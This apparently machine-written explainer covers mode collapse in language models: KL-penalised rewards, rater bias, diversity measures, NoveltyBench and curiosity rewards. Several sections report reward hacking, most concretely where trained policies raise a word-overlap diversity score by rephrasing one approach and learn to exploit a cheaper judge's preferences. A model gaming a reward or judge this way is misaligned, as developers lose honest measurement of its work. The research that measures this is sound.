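# Novelty and diversity rewards for countering mode collapse in language models

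## Why training on a reward makes a model's answers alike

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws one at random, so the same question can get a different reply each time. Researchers call this distribution the model's *policy*. In *mode collapse*, the policy concentrates on a few answers even though many others are as good. This happens mostly after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for a joke about cars five times and got the same one each time, in which the car had a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. When they asked five times for a joke about drinking, they got five wordings of one pun about scientists and atoms.

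A single user may never notice this, because each reply looks fine on its own, but the repetition shows across many replies. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. On average, a model's most common name accounted for 21 to 23% of its characters, whether or not the prompt warned against clichéd names. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the civil registry. Switching on a model's reasoning mode did not help. Most of the models tested are small or inexpensive, so flagship models may do better, but mode collapse clearly persists.

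Poetry shows much the same pattern. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models released in 2024 and 2025. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model also had a long tail of words and rhymes that it seldom used. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the data they should match, so collapse is not universal.

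### Rewards, penalties and two training methods

Developers start from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text from a large corpus. All later training is called *post-training*. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then train the model on some judgement of answer quality.

For tasks such as mathematics, a program can score each answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. No such program exists for jokes or essays, so developers train a *reward model* to score them. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to assign scores whose difference predicts which answer the raters prefer.

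As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a learned reward always has some error. Training can push a policy towards answers that the reward scores too highly because of that error. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. The usual precaution is a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the policy and q(y) its probability under the reference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum over all answers of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β.

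Work on diversity often uses two methods. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average score to get each answer's *advantage*. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, so it needs no sampling loop. It shifts the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model's probabilities.

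Mode collapse and reward hacking are separate failures. A policy can collapse onto one excellent joke without exploiting a flaw in the reward, because the reward gives it no incentive to tell a different one.

### What the penalised objective asks for

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. One can work out exactly which policy does best. Suppose we move a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the maximum no such move can pay, so the marginal value of probability, r(y) − β · log(p(y)/q(y)) − β, must be the same for every answer y with reward r(y). Solving for p(y) gives

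p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). DPO rests on the same formula read backwards: β · log(p(y)/q(y)) serves as the reward, up to a constant, so the method needs no separate reward model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this maximum is unique and draws a comforting corollary: any answer with non-zero probability under the reference keeps a non-zero probability, so the KL penalty prevents collapse. That is true to the letter. But non-zero can be very small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look at the ratio between two answers, from which Z cancels:

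p(y₁)/p(y₂) = q(y₁)/q(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, and let the reward model score them 1.0 and 0.9.

| β | Odds in favour of the answer scored 1.0 | Split, if these are the only two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% / 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% / 27% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% / 0.005% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 100% / 0% for any practical purpose |

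The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the penalty, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. A reward model will rarely give two equally good jokes the same score. A gap of 0.1 may be only noise, but with a weak penalty it determines which joke the model favors.

The coefficient β also affects whether the trained model favors the answer with the higher reward or the one that was more likely under the reference model. In one of their simulations, the first answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the trained model gives the two answers equal probability when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. It favors the first answer when β is larger than this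 and the second when β is smaller.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential term is exp(0) = 1, and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as under the reference, whatever β is. This is the normal case for correct solutions under a 1-or-0 reward. If the reference produces one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect because training never promotes the rarer correct answer. Penalising the divergence in the opposite direction, known as forward KL, does not change this. However, the formula does not widen the gap between equally good answers, so if a policy ends up narrower than its reference over such answers, something else must be the cause.

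### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues locate one cause in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this habit into their comparisons, the reward model learns it, and its score becomes the true quality t(y) plus a bonus for familiarity. The probability that a base model gives to a text is a convenient stand-in for how familiar the text is. With α as the weight of the bonus, and leaving out a noise term that cancels,

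r(y) = t(y) + α · log q(y)

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(t(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference distribution to a power above one, even among answers of identical true quality. Suppose two equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 60% and 40%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. If β is lowered to 0.01, the power is 11 and the likelier joke's share rises to almost 99%.

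Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher per-token probability tended to receive the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 under Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 under GLM 4.5 Base. Raising an answer's typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of receiving the higher score by 17 to 19 percentage points. The estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness.

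They then sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets and tested them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This wider test is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating, so the more probable answers may simply be better. Also, in one dataset, GPT-4 rated the answers instead of people.

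The HelpSteer result is fairly good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much collapse it causes. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so familiar phrasing may sometimes deserve its higher score. The estimate of 0.57 also concerns probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so it can't be put directly into the exponent to predict the amount of collapse.

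### Frequent answers collect more updates

The formula describes where training would end if it ran all the way to its optimum. Developers stop earlier than that, and some drop the KL penalty altogether, so the path matters too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that training pushes towards a higher average reward and nothing else. With a(y) as the advantage, the logarithm of the ratio p(y₁)/p(y₂) changes at the rate

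p(y₁) · a(y₁) − p(y₂) · a(y₂)

The size of each answer's update is proportional to the answer's own probability. For example, suppose a GRPO group of ten samples contains answer A five times, an equally correct answer B three times, and wrong answers twice. The average reward is 0.8, so every correct sample has an advantage of 0.2. But five samples raise A's probability and only three raise B's. A's lead grows, the next group contains more copies of A, and the gap widens again, even though both answers earn the same reward.

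Sinha and colleagues tested this on a toy grid with four equally rewarded peaks. GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, even with a bonus for randomness. Dividing each reward by the answer's frequency in the group cancels the multiplier, and doing so recovered all four peaks. The two methods differed much less in a four-dimensional version of the grid.

Their paper calls collapse inevitable, but they assume the leading answer's advantage stays fixed as its probability grows. Among equally good answers, the advantage shrinks as the bad ones disappear. If all ten samples are correct, the average reward is 1, every advantage is zero and the reward stops changing the policy. The feedback works only while some answers still score lower. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference proportions, but a weak penalty has only a weak effect.

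*PRISM* (2026) notes that once the samples have collapsed, the reward gives feedback on variants of a single solution, and improvement stalls. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to find out users' preferences asked eight users the same three questions in the same order, even though the users' preferences had nothing in common.

### Where in post-training the variety goes

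These explanations concern rewards and preferences, but in the most detailed measurement from 2026, the biggest single loss of diversity came before training used either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. The study drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

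| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips SFT and DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, and imitating them immediately made its answers less diverse. The Instruct line started from the collapsed Think checkpoint but was trained on data from more sources. It recovered a median 40% of the lost diversity, so broader data can partly reverse the collapse. DPO then removed much of the diversity that the Instruct line had recovered.

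The RL-Zero row is hard to explain by the reward alone. RL-Zero was trained with GRPO-style updates and no KL penalty, yet it kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. One reason may be that its reward did not apply to many of the tasks. For instance, the reward did not score creative writing, where RL-Zero stayed as diverse as the base model and won only about half of its comparisons against it. Where a reward did apply, the loss of diversity could be large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

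Some of the loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, while 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a steadier decline in the older OLMo-2. The model drew repeatedly from simple distributions, such as a fair coin, and the researchers measured how far the results strayed from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO raised the error by similar amounts, and the reward stage raised it least. Further training does not always increase the error.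 A Qwen2.5 model trained further on large amounts of code did no worse than its base (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.540.

The gap in diversity between base and instruction-tuned models widens with model size. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion write stories, and compared features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely, and in their own training runs, more fine-tuning examples did lower diversity further. The pattern depends on the measure, though. Among the poems Matthews and Hamilton compared, those from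 the two smallest Qwen3 models had the highest word overlap.

### Why a higher temperature helps little

Sampling more randomly can make answers more varied, but it has less effect when a model strongly favors one answer. Before each token, the model scores every candidate and divides the scores by a setting called *temperature* before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between scores, but those gaps can be large. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they forbade 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

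On some of the tasks, the log-probability of the most likely option was 14 natural-log units higher than that of the next, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. A temperature of 2, the highest the interface allows, halves the gap to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split between the two options would require a temperature of about 17.

When the gap is small enough, raising the temperature can close it, but this weakens the policy's preference for better answers as well as for familiar ones. If we sample whole answers from the policy with the familiarity bonus above at temperature 1 + α/β, the reference term returns to its original power, but the quality term weakens from exp(t(y)/β) to exp(t(y)/(α + β)), so worse answers become more likely along with unfamiliar ones. In practice, sampling works token by token, so a higher temperature can also introduce spelling and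 grammar errors.

Changing the request can recover some of the lost variety. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could write down a distribution almost perfectly (an error of 0.03) but failed to draw from it (0.52). Zhang and colleagues exploit this by asking for several answers with their probabilities in one request, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This result is in tension with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that no change made at the time of use is enough on its own, although they only tested removing the reasoning step and did not change the request. Even so, diversity stayed about a third below the base model's level, and writing out several candidates takes more compute for every request. Developers have to change the policy itself to make up the shortfall.

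## How diversity is measured, and how random text scores

To reward a policy for varied answers, developers need a program that scores how varied a set of answers is. Researchers have no standard measure, so Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, computed eleven on the same texts, and the measures did not always agree. A poor measure does more harm in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the policy to raise its score in whatever way is easiest.

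### Difference within a set and difference from a reference

*Diversity*, in the strict sense, is how much a policy's answers differ from each other. *Novelty* is how much an answer differs from something outside the set, such as the model's earlier outputs or a library of human writing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, define both with the same distance d. Diversity is the expected distance between two answers y and y′ drawn independently for the same prompt:

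diversity = E[ d(y, y′) ]

Novelty is the expected distance between an answer and the closest of K reference answers r₁ to r_K:

novelty = E[ min over j of d(y, r_j) ]

A policy that always tells the same joke has no diversity, even if its novelty is high because nobody has heard the joke before. Picking evenly from a famous joke book gives high diversity but no novelty relative to that book. The novelty formula uses the closest reference rather than an average over all of them. With an average, an answer could copy one reference word for word and still score well if the others were far away.

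A novelty score also depends on the reference it is measured against. Chen and colleagues use answers from an unmodified model. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares generated stories with the nearest passage in a collection of 1,003 classic science fiction novels. If the reference is the policy's own history, an answer stops being novel once it joins that history.

### Four common measures

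*Distinct-n* looks at sequences of n consecutive words. Following the definition in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), one pools the sequences from all the answers and computes

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

The distinct-n score is 1 if no sequence of n words occurs twice. Repetition lowers the score, whether it occurs within one answer or across answers. Distinct-n ignores meaning, so "film" and "movie" count as different words.

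Distinct-n is also sensitive to length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that long texts inevitably reuse words, so their score falls even when their content is just as varied. Instruction-tuned models tend to write longer answers than base models, which can make them look less diverse than they are. If distinct-n were used as a reward without a length correction, it would also encourage a policy to write less.

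*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU takes the short word sequences in a translation, usually one to four words long, and calculates what share of them also appear in reference translations. It combines the shares for the different lengths into one number and penalises translations that are too short. Self-BLEU uses the other answers in the set as the references. For m answers,

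self-BLEU = (1/m) · Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all the other answers)

Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers, so a lower score means more variety. Repetition within a single answer doesn't necessarily raise the score. Like distinct-n, self-BLEU doesn't account for meaning, so paraphrases can count as variety.

*Mean pairwise cosine distance* is the most common measure of embedding dispersion. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. Averaging over all pairs of answers gives

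dispersion = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ over pairs i < j of [ 1 − (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|) ]

Measuring diversity with embeddings can recognise paraphrases, but it only captures the differences that the embedding model represents. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained to represent meaning, the two groups had almost the same dispersion (0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models). With one trained to represent style, dispersion was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models.

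Averaging also loses information about how the answers are arranged. If every vector has length 1, the squared length of their sum is m plus twice the sum of all the pairwise cosines, and the formula reduces to

dispersion = m/(m − 1) · (1 − |v̄|²)

where v̄ is the average vector. The only thing that matters is how close the average is to zero. Four answers pointing in four evenly spaced directions score 4/3, the highest possible value for four answers. Two answers that point in opposite directions, each given twice, also score 4/3. A measure of the volume that the vectors span would separate these cases, because duplicates add no volume.

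*Semantic entropy* starts by sorting the answers into semantic clusters, each holding answers that say the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in cluster c, then

semantic entropy = − Σ over clusters c of p_c · log p_c

The entropy of the clusters is 0 when all m answers are in one cluster and reaches its maximum, log m, when each answer has its own. Its exponential is the effective number of meanings. If three answers are in one cluster and a fourth is in another, the entropy is 0.56, or about 1.75 effective meanings.

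Semantic entropy is designed to ignore wording, but it also ignores how far apart the clusters are in meaning. If baking bread and baking a cake fall into separate clusters, they count as no more alike than baking bread and phoning a friend. A person or program has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and mistakes in that step directly affect the score.

### A worked example

Suppose four policies each give four answers to "Give one idea for a rainy afternoon".

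| Set | Answers |
|---|---|
| (a) Identical | bake some fresh bread (four times) |
| (b) Paraphrases | bake some fresh bread; make a homemade loaf; try baking a loaf; prepare and bake dough |
| (c) Different ideas | bake some fresh bread; play a board game; watch an old film; phone an old friend |
| (d) Random words | copper seven lately fern; under violin tax maple; gravel sing of Tuesday; blink orchard nine because |

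Each answer has four words and therefore three two-word sequences, so each set has twelve. In set (a), the same three sequences occur four times, so distinct-2 is 3/12. Sets (b) and (d) have no repeats and score 12/12. In set (c), "an old" occurs in two answers, so the score is 11/12.

A simplified self-BLEU is the share of each answer's two-word sequences that also occur in another answer of the set, averaged over the four answers. Every sequence in set (a) is shared, so the score is 1. Sets (b) and (d) score 0. In set (c), the shares are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 1/6.

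The embedding measure needs vectors. These are invented, and have two dimensions where real embeddings have hundreds or thousands:

| Set | Invented vectors |
|---|---|
| (a) | (1, 0) four times |
| (b) | (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28), (0.8, 0.6) |
| (c) | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1), (0.8, −0.6) |
| (d) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) |

All the vectors have length 1, so the short formula applies. In set (c), for example, the vectors add up to (2.4, 1.2), the average is (0.6, 0.3), its squared length is 0.45, and the dispersion is 4/3 · 0.55 = 0.73.

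For semantic entropy, sets (a) and (b) each form one cluster and set (c) forms four. No two strings in set (d) mean the same thing, so the rule, read literally, also gives four clusters.

| Set | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) | Simplified self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Dispersion, invented vectors | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Identical | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Paraphrases | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
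| (c) Different ideas | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| (d) Random words | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.39 |

Both word-based measures score four wordings of one idea above four different ideas. The embedding measure and semantic entropy do not, but the random words score at least as high as the four different ideas in every column.

The results for the word-based measures don't depend on the particular words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word sequences, so twelve random ones will almost never include a repeat. The dispersion result is less certain, because a real embedding model might place all nonsense in the same region. Semantic entropy depends on how the clustering treats nonsense. If all meaningless strings go in one cluster, set (d) scores 0, but the clustering then includes a test of whether text makes sense.

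The four formulas compare the answers only with each other. They don't take the prompt into account or check whether the answers are sensible or good. If the prompt asked for ideas for a rainy afternoon, four good soup recipes could score just as well as four good ideas.

### NoveltyBench

Two evaluations used in many experiments on diversity rewards also measure the quality of answers. The first, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,100 prompts that invite many different answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". The researchers wrote 100 of them and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

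The researchers count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and kept the other 100 for testing. To score a model, a program goes through k of its answers in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing cluster. The answer joins the first cluster where the classifier finds a match, or starts a new one if there is no match. The final number of clusters is called distinct_k, which is easy to confuse with distinct-n.

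The paper's main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, but an appendix gives 71%. Both report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.811. On the 100 test pairs, that score is possible with 21 errors (90/111) but not with 29, so 79% is probably the right figure. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

Errors of this size affect the count. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers one time in five, independently each time, ten answers with the same meaning would form about two clusters on average. Small differences between low-scoring models may therefore mean little.

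NoveltyBench also has a score that includes quality. It imagines a user who looks at one answer after another and, after each, asks for the next with probability p, set to 0.8. An answer only has value if it starts a new cluster:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σᵢ p^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new cluster and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the answer's quality score from a reward model, on a scale of 1 to 10. If the reward model gives 8 to every sensible answer and 1 to every random string in the rainy-afternoon example, sets (a) and (b) have a utility of 2.7 and set (c) has 8. Set (d) has a utility of 1, even if the classifier puts each random string in its own cluster.

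The results for real models show that a high count of distinct answers can come from a model that gives many poor ones, so the two scores belong together. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the twenty models tested, had the most distinct answers (6.74 out of 10), but its utility was only 2.81. GPT-4o had 2.88 distinct answers and a higher utility of 3.27. Gemma 2 2B had the best utility, 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers. The utility score is also open to reward hacking, because its quality scores come from a reward model.

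### Pass@k

For problems with a checkable answer, researchers usually report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Since nobody knows s exactly, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The chance that a random selection of k of these answers includes a correct one is

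pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If three answers out of ten are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The reported figure is the average over all problems.

Pass@k rewards variety across attempts. A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a policy with a 50% chance on every problem. At k = 8, the first policy still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.996.

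Unlike the four measures above, pass@k tests for correctness, but randomness can still raise it when there are few possible answers. On questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90. A policy that knows 80% of the answers and repeats the same wrong option for the rest has a pass@8 of only 0.80. Pass@8 should therefore be read alongside pass@1, which is 0.25 for guessing and 0.80 for the other policy. Pass@k also does not measure whether the correct solutions differ from each other.

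### How well the measures agree with people

To test a diversity measure, researchers need texts whose diversity they already know. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then pick one response and rephrase it five times. These sets are human-written versions of (c) and (b) in the rainy-afternoon example. Other workers rated the diversity of each set. The table shows the percentage of sets that the best single cut-off on each score classified correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

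| Score | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did much better than word counts and came close to the human raters on two of the three tasks. The order changed when Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature of answers from language models. Distinct-n then tracked the temperature more closely than the raters did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the raters. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, not its content. Some of the change in form was broken language. At a temperature of 1.1, one ending to a story about a house fire read "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

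Agreement with temperature is therefore weak evidence that a measure captures differences in ideas, though researchers still use it. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) reports that its own measure, PLDiv, tracked temperature better than all the others. When the measures were compared with human ratings of 200 sets of ten responses, PLDiv led on every task only with the two most recent embedding models.

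In the largest recent comparison, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures without using human ratings. They used collections of 10,000 items in which they controlled the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. A good measure should rise with each of these. Mean pairwise cosine distance did well on simulated vectors, but on Wikipedia sentences its average correlation with the correct order fell to about half. Several other measures beat it on all three properties, and Su, Wegmann and colleagues advise against using it.

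That advice may not carry over fully to rewards, because a training group holds perhaps a dozen answers to one prompt rather than 10,000 sentences on up to 50 topics. The result also varied with the embedding model. With one of the newer models, mean pairwise distance captured the number of topics and how evenly the items were spread reasonably well. But the weakness comes at least partly from the formula, since very different arrangements can have the same average vector.

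Some evidence is more favourable to the simple measures. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) found that human diversity ratings of stories correlated strongly with both word-overlap scores and cosine similarity. This can be consistent with Tevet and Berant's findings. In ordinary generated stories, a different plot usually brings different words, so word overlap can indicate how much the ideas differ. Tevet and Berant's crowd workers deliberately broke that link by rephrasing one idea, and a policy trained on a word-based reward has an incentive to break it too.

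The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. In one experiment by Jo and Raghavan, 200 people wrote short stories, half of them with help from GPT-5 mini. By the final version, word-based measures showed almost no difference between the two groups, but embedding measures still showed that the AI-assisted stories were more alike. Jo and Raghavan suggest that people had varied the wording while keeping a similar narrative and style.

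### Measures of mathematical strategy

In mathematics, researchers often want to know whether a model can solve a problem in different ways. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, took 80 pairs of correct solutions and had two annotators per pair judge whether the solutions used the same approach. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs.

Two-word overlap and embedding distance both misjudged many pairs of solutions, partly because correct solutions to a problem share much of their text, such as the restated question, whatever their approach. When the researchers made small changes to wording or notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach also scored as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

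GPT-5.2 did better as a judge, matching the human labels on 85% of the pairs. It was reliable on clear cases, differing from the human labels on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed. By subtraction, it must have differed on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, whose labels the researchers had settled themselves, so it was not reliable on borderline cases.

Lee and colleagues then used this judge to count the different approaches among 16 correct solutions from models trained with diversity rewards. The base model, Qwen2.5 3B, averaged 2.30 approaches. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 1.79, although it raised pass@32 on a separate set of competition problems from 60% to 64%. A reward for low word overlap between solutions reduced the number of approaches further, to 1.52, even though diversity as measured by word overlap did not fall. Later in training, 81% of the gain on that measure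 came from greater variation between solutions that used the same approach. This is an observed case of the kind of gaming illustrated by set (b).

Rewarding the number of approaches directly did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues used a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5 35B, to group the correct solutions during training and gave higher rewards to solutions in small groups. By that judge's count, the trained models had between 1.66 and 1.79 approaches, about the same as with ordinary GRPO (1.70). By GPT-5.2's count, they had 1.43 to 1.50, well below ordinary GRPO's 1.79. The researchers conclude that the policy learned to exploit the training judge's preferences. The gap between the two judges' counts supports this, but the policy gained little even by Qwen's count, and the experiment covered only one model size. A measure that agrees with people before training may not stay valid once a policy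 trains on it.

### Dispersion that is only randomness

Li and colleagues warn that a larger distance from a reference corpus, or a wider spread in embedding space, may reflect randomness rather than better writing. They therefore read these measures alongside quality scores from a language model judge. In their main comparison, five ways of generating stories ranked in nearly the same order on the judge's scores and on the novelty measures, so the problem they warn about did not occur there.

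Some of the settings with the highest diversity scores in *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* also produced seriously degraded text. This is not evidence of a model gaming a diversity reward, because no policy had learned to write badly for a reward.

Human ratings of diversity partly reflect quality, even when researchers don't want them to. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied but poor sets. In the main experiments, they asked raters to judge quality separately and then ignore it when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests the same effect as a possible reason why people rated one training method's stories as less diverse than the automatic measure did. Language models used as judges can show this effect too. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and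 Alignment* (2025) raised the temperature until the text became unintelligible, and its model judge often rated the low-quality answers as less diverse in content and perspective.

Agreement with human raters is hard to interpret as a test of a diversity measure. A measure can disagree with raters because it misses differences in meaning, or because the raters mark down writing that is varied but bad. A judge that penalises nonsense may be safer as a reward than a pure distance measure, but it mixes quality with diversity, and developers may want to control them separately.

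Chen and colleagues measure diversity and quality separately. Their method searches for a set of instructions that make a model's answers differ. It accepts an instruction only if the answers reach a minimum quality, because incoherent answers can also differ greatly from one another. On a judge's scale from 1 to 5, the method raised average diversity from 1.92 to 3.43 and novelty from 1.00 to 3.34, but average quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30 despite the minimum.

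## Rewarding difference from past outputs

One way to counter mode collapse is to compare each new text with all the texts the policy wrote earlier in training and lower the reward if it resembles any of them. The idea comes from reinforcement learning for games and robots, where researchers had already found its main weakness.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

In many tasks, an *agent* (the program that learns to act) gets a reward only when it finishes. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent in a simulated nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. With this reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from.

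They then added a reward for *curiosity*. A second network predicts an embedding of what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse:

curiosity reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The predictions improve and the reward shrinks in places the agent has visited often, which pushes it towards places it has seen less. With this reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

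An agent that maximises prediction error will seek out randomness, because when an action's outcome is random, even a perfect predictor can't bring the average reward below the entropy of the outcomes. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment about a television that shows random pictures. Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an action for changing the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The problem had not appeared in the video games they tested.

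*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which also proposed a first solution of rewarding only prediction errors that shrink over time. In the grid experiments of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), the prediction error on random cells stays high however long training runs, and noise can distort even a reward for shrinking errors.

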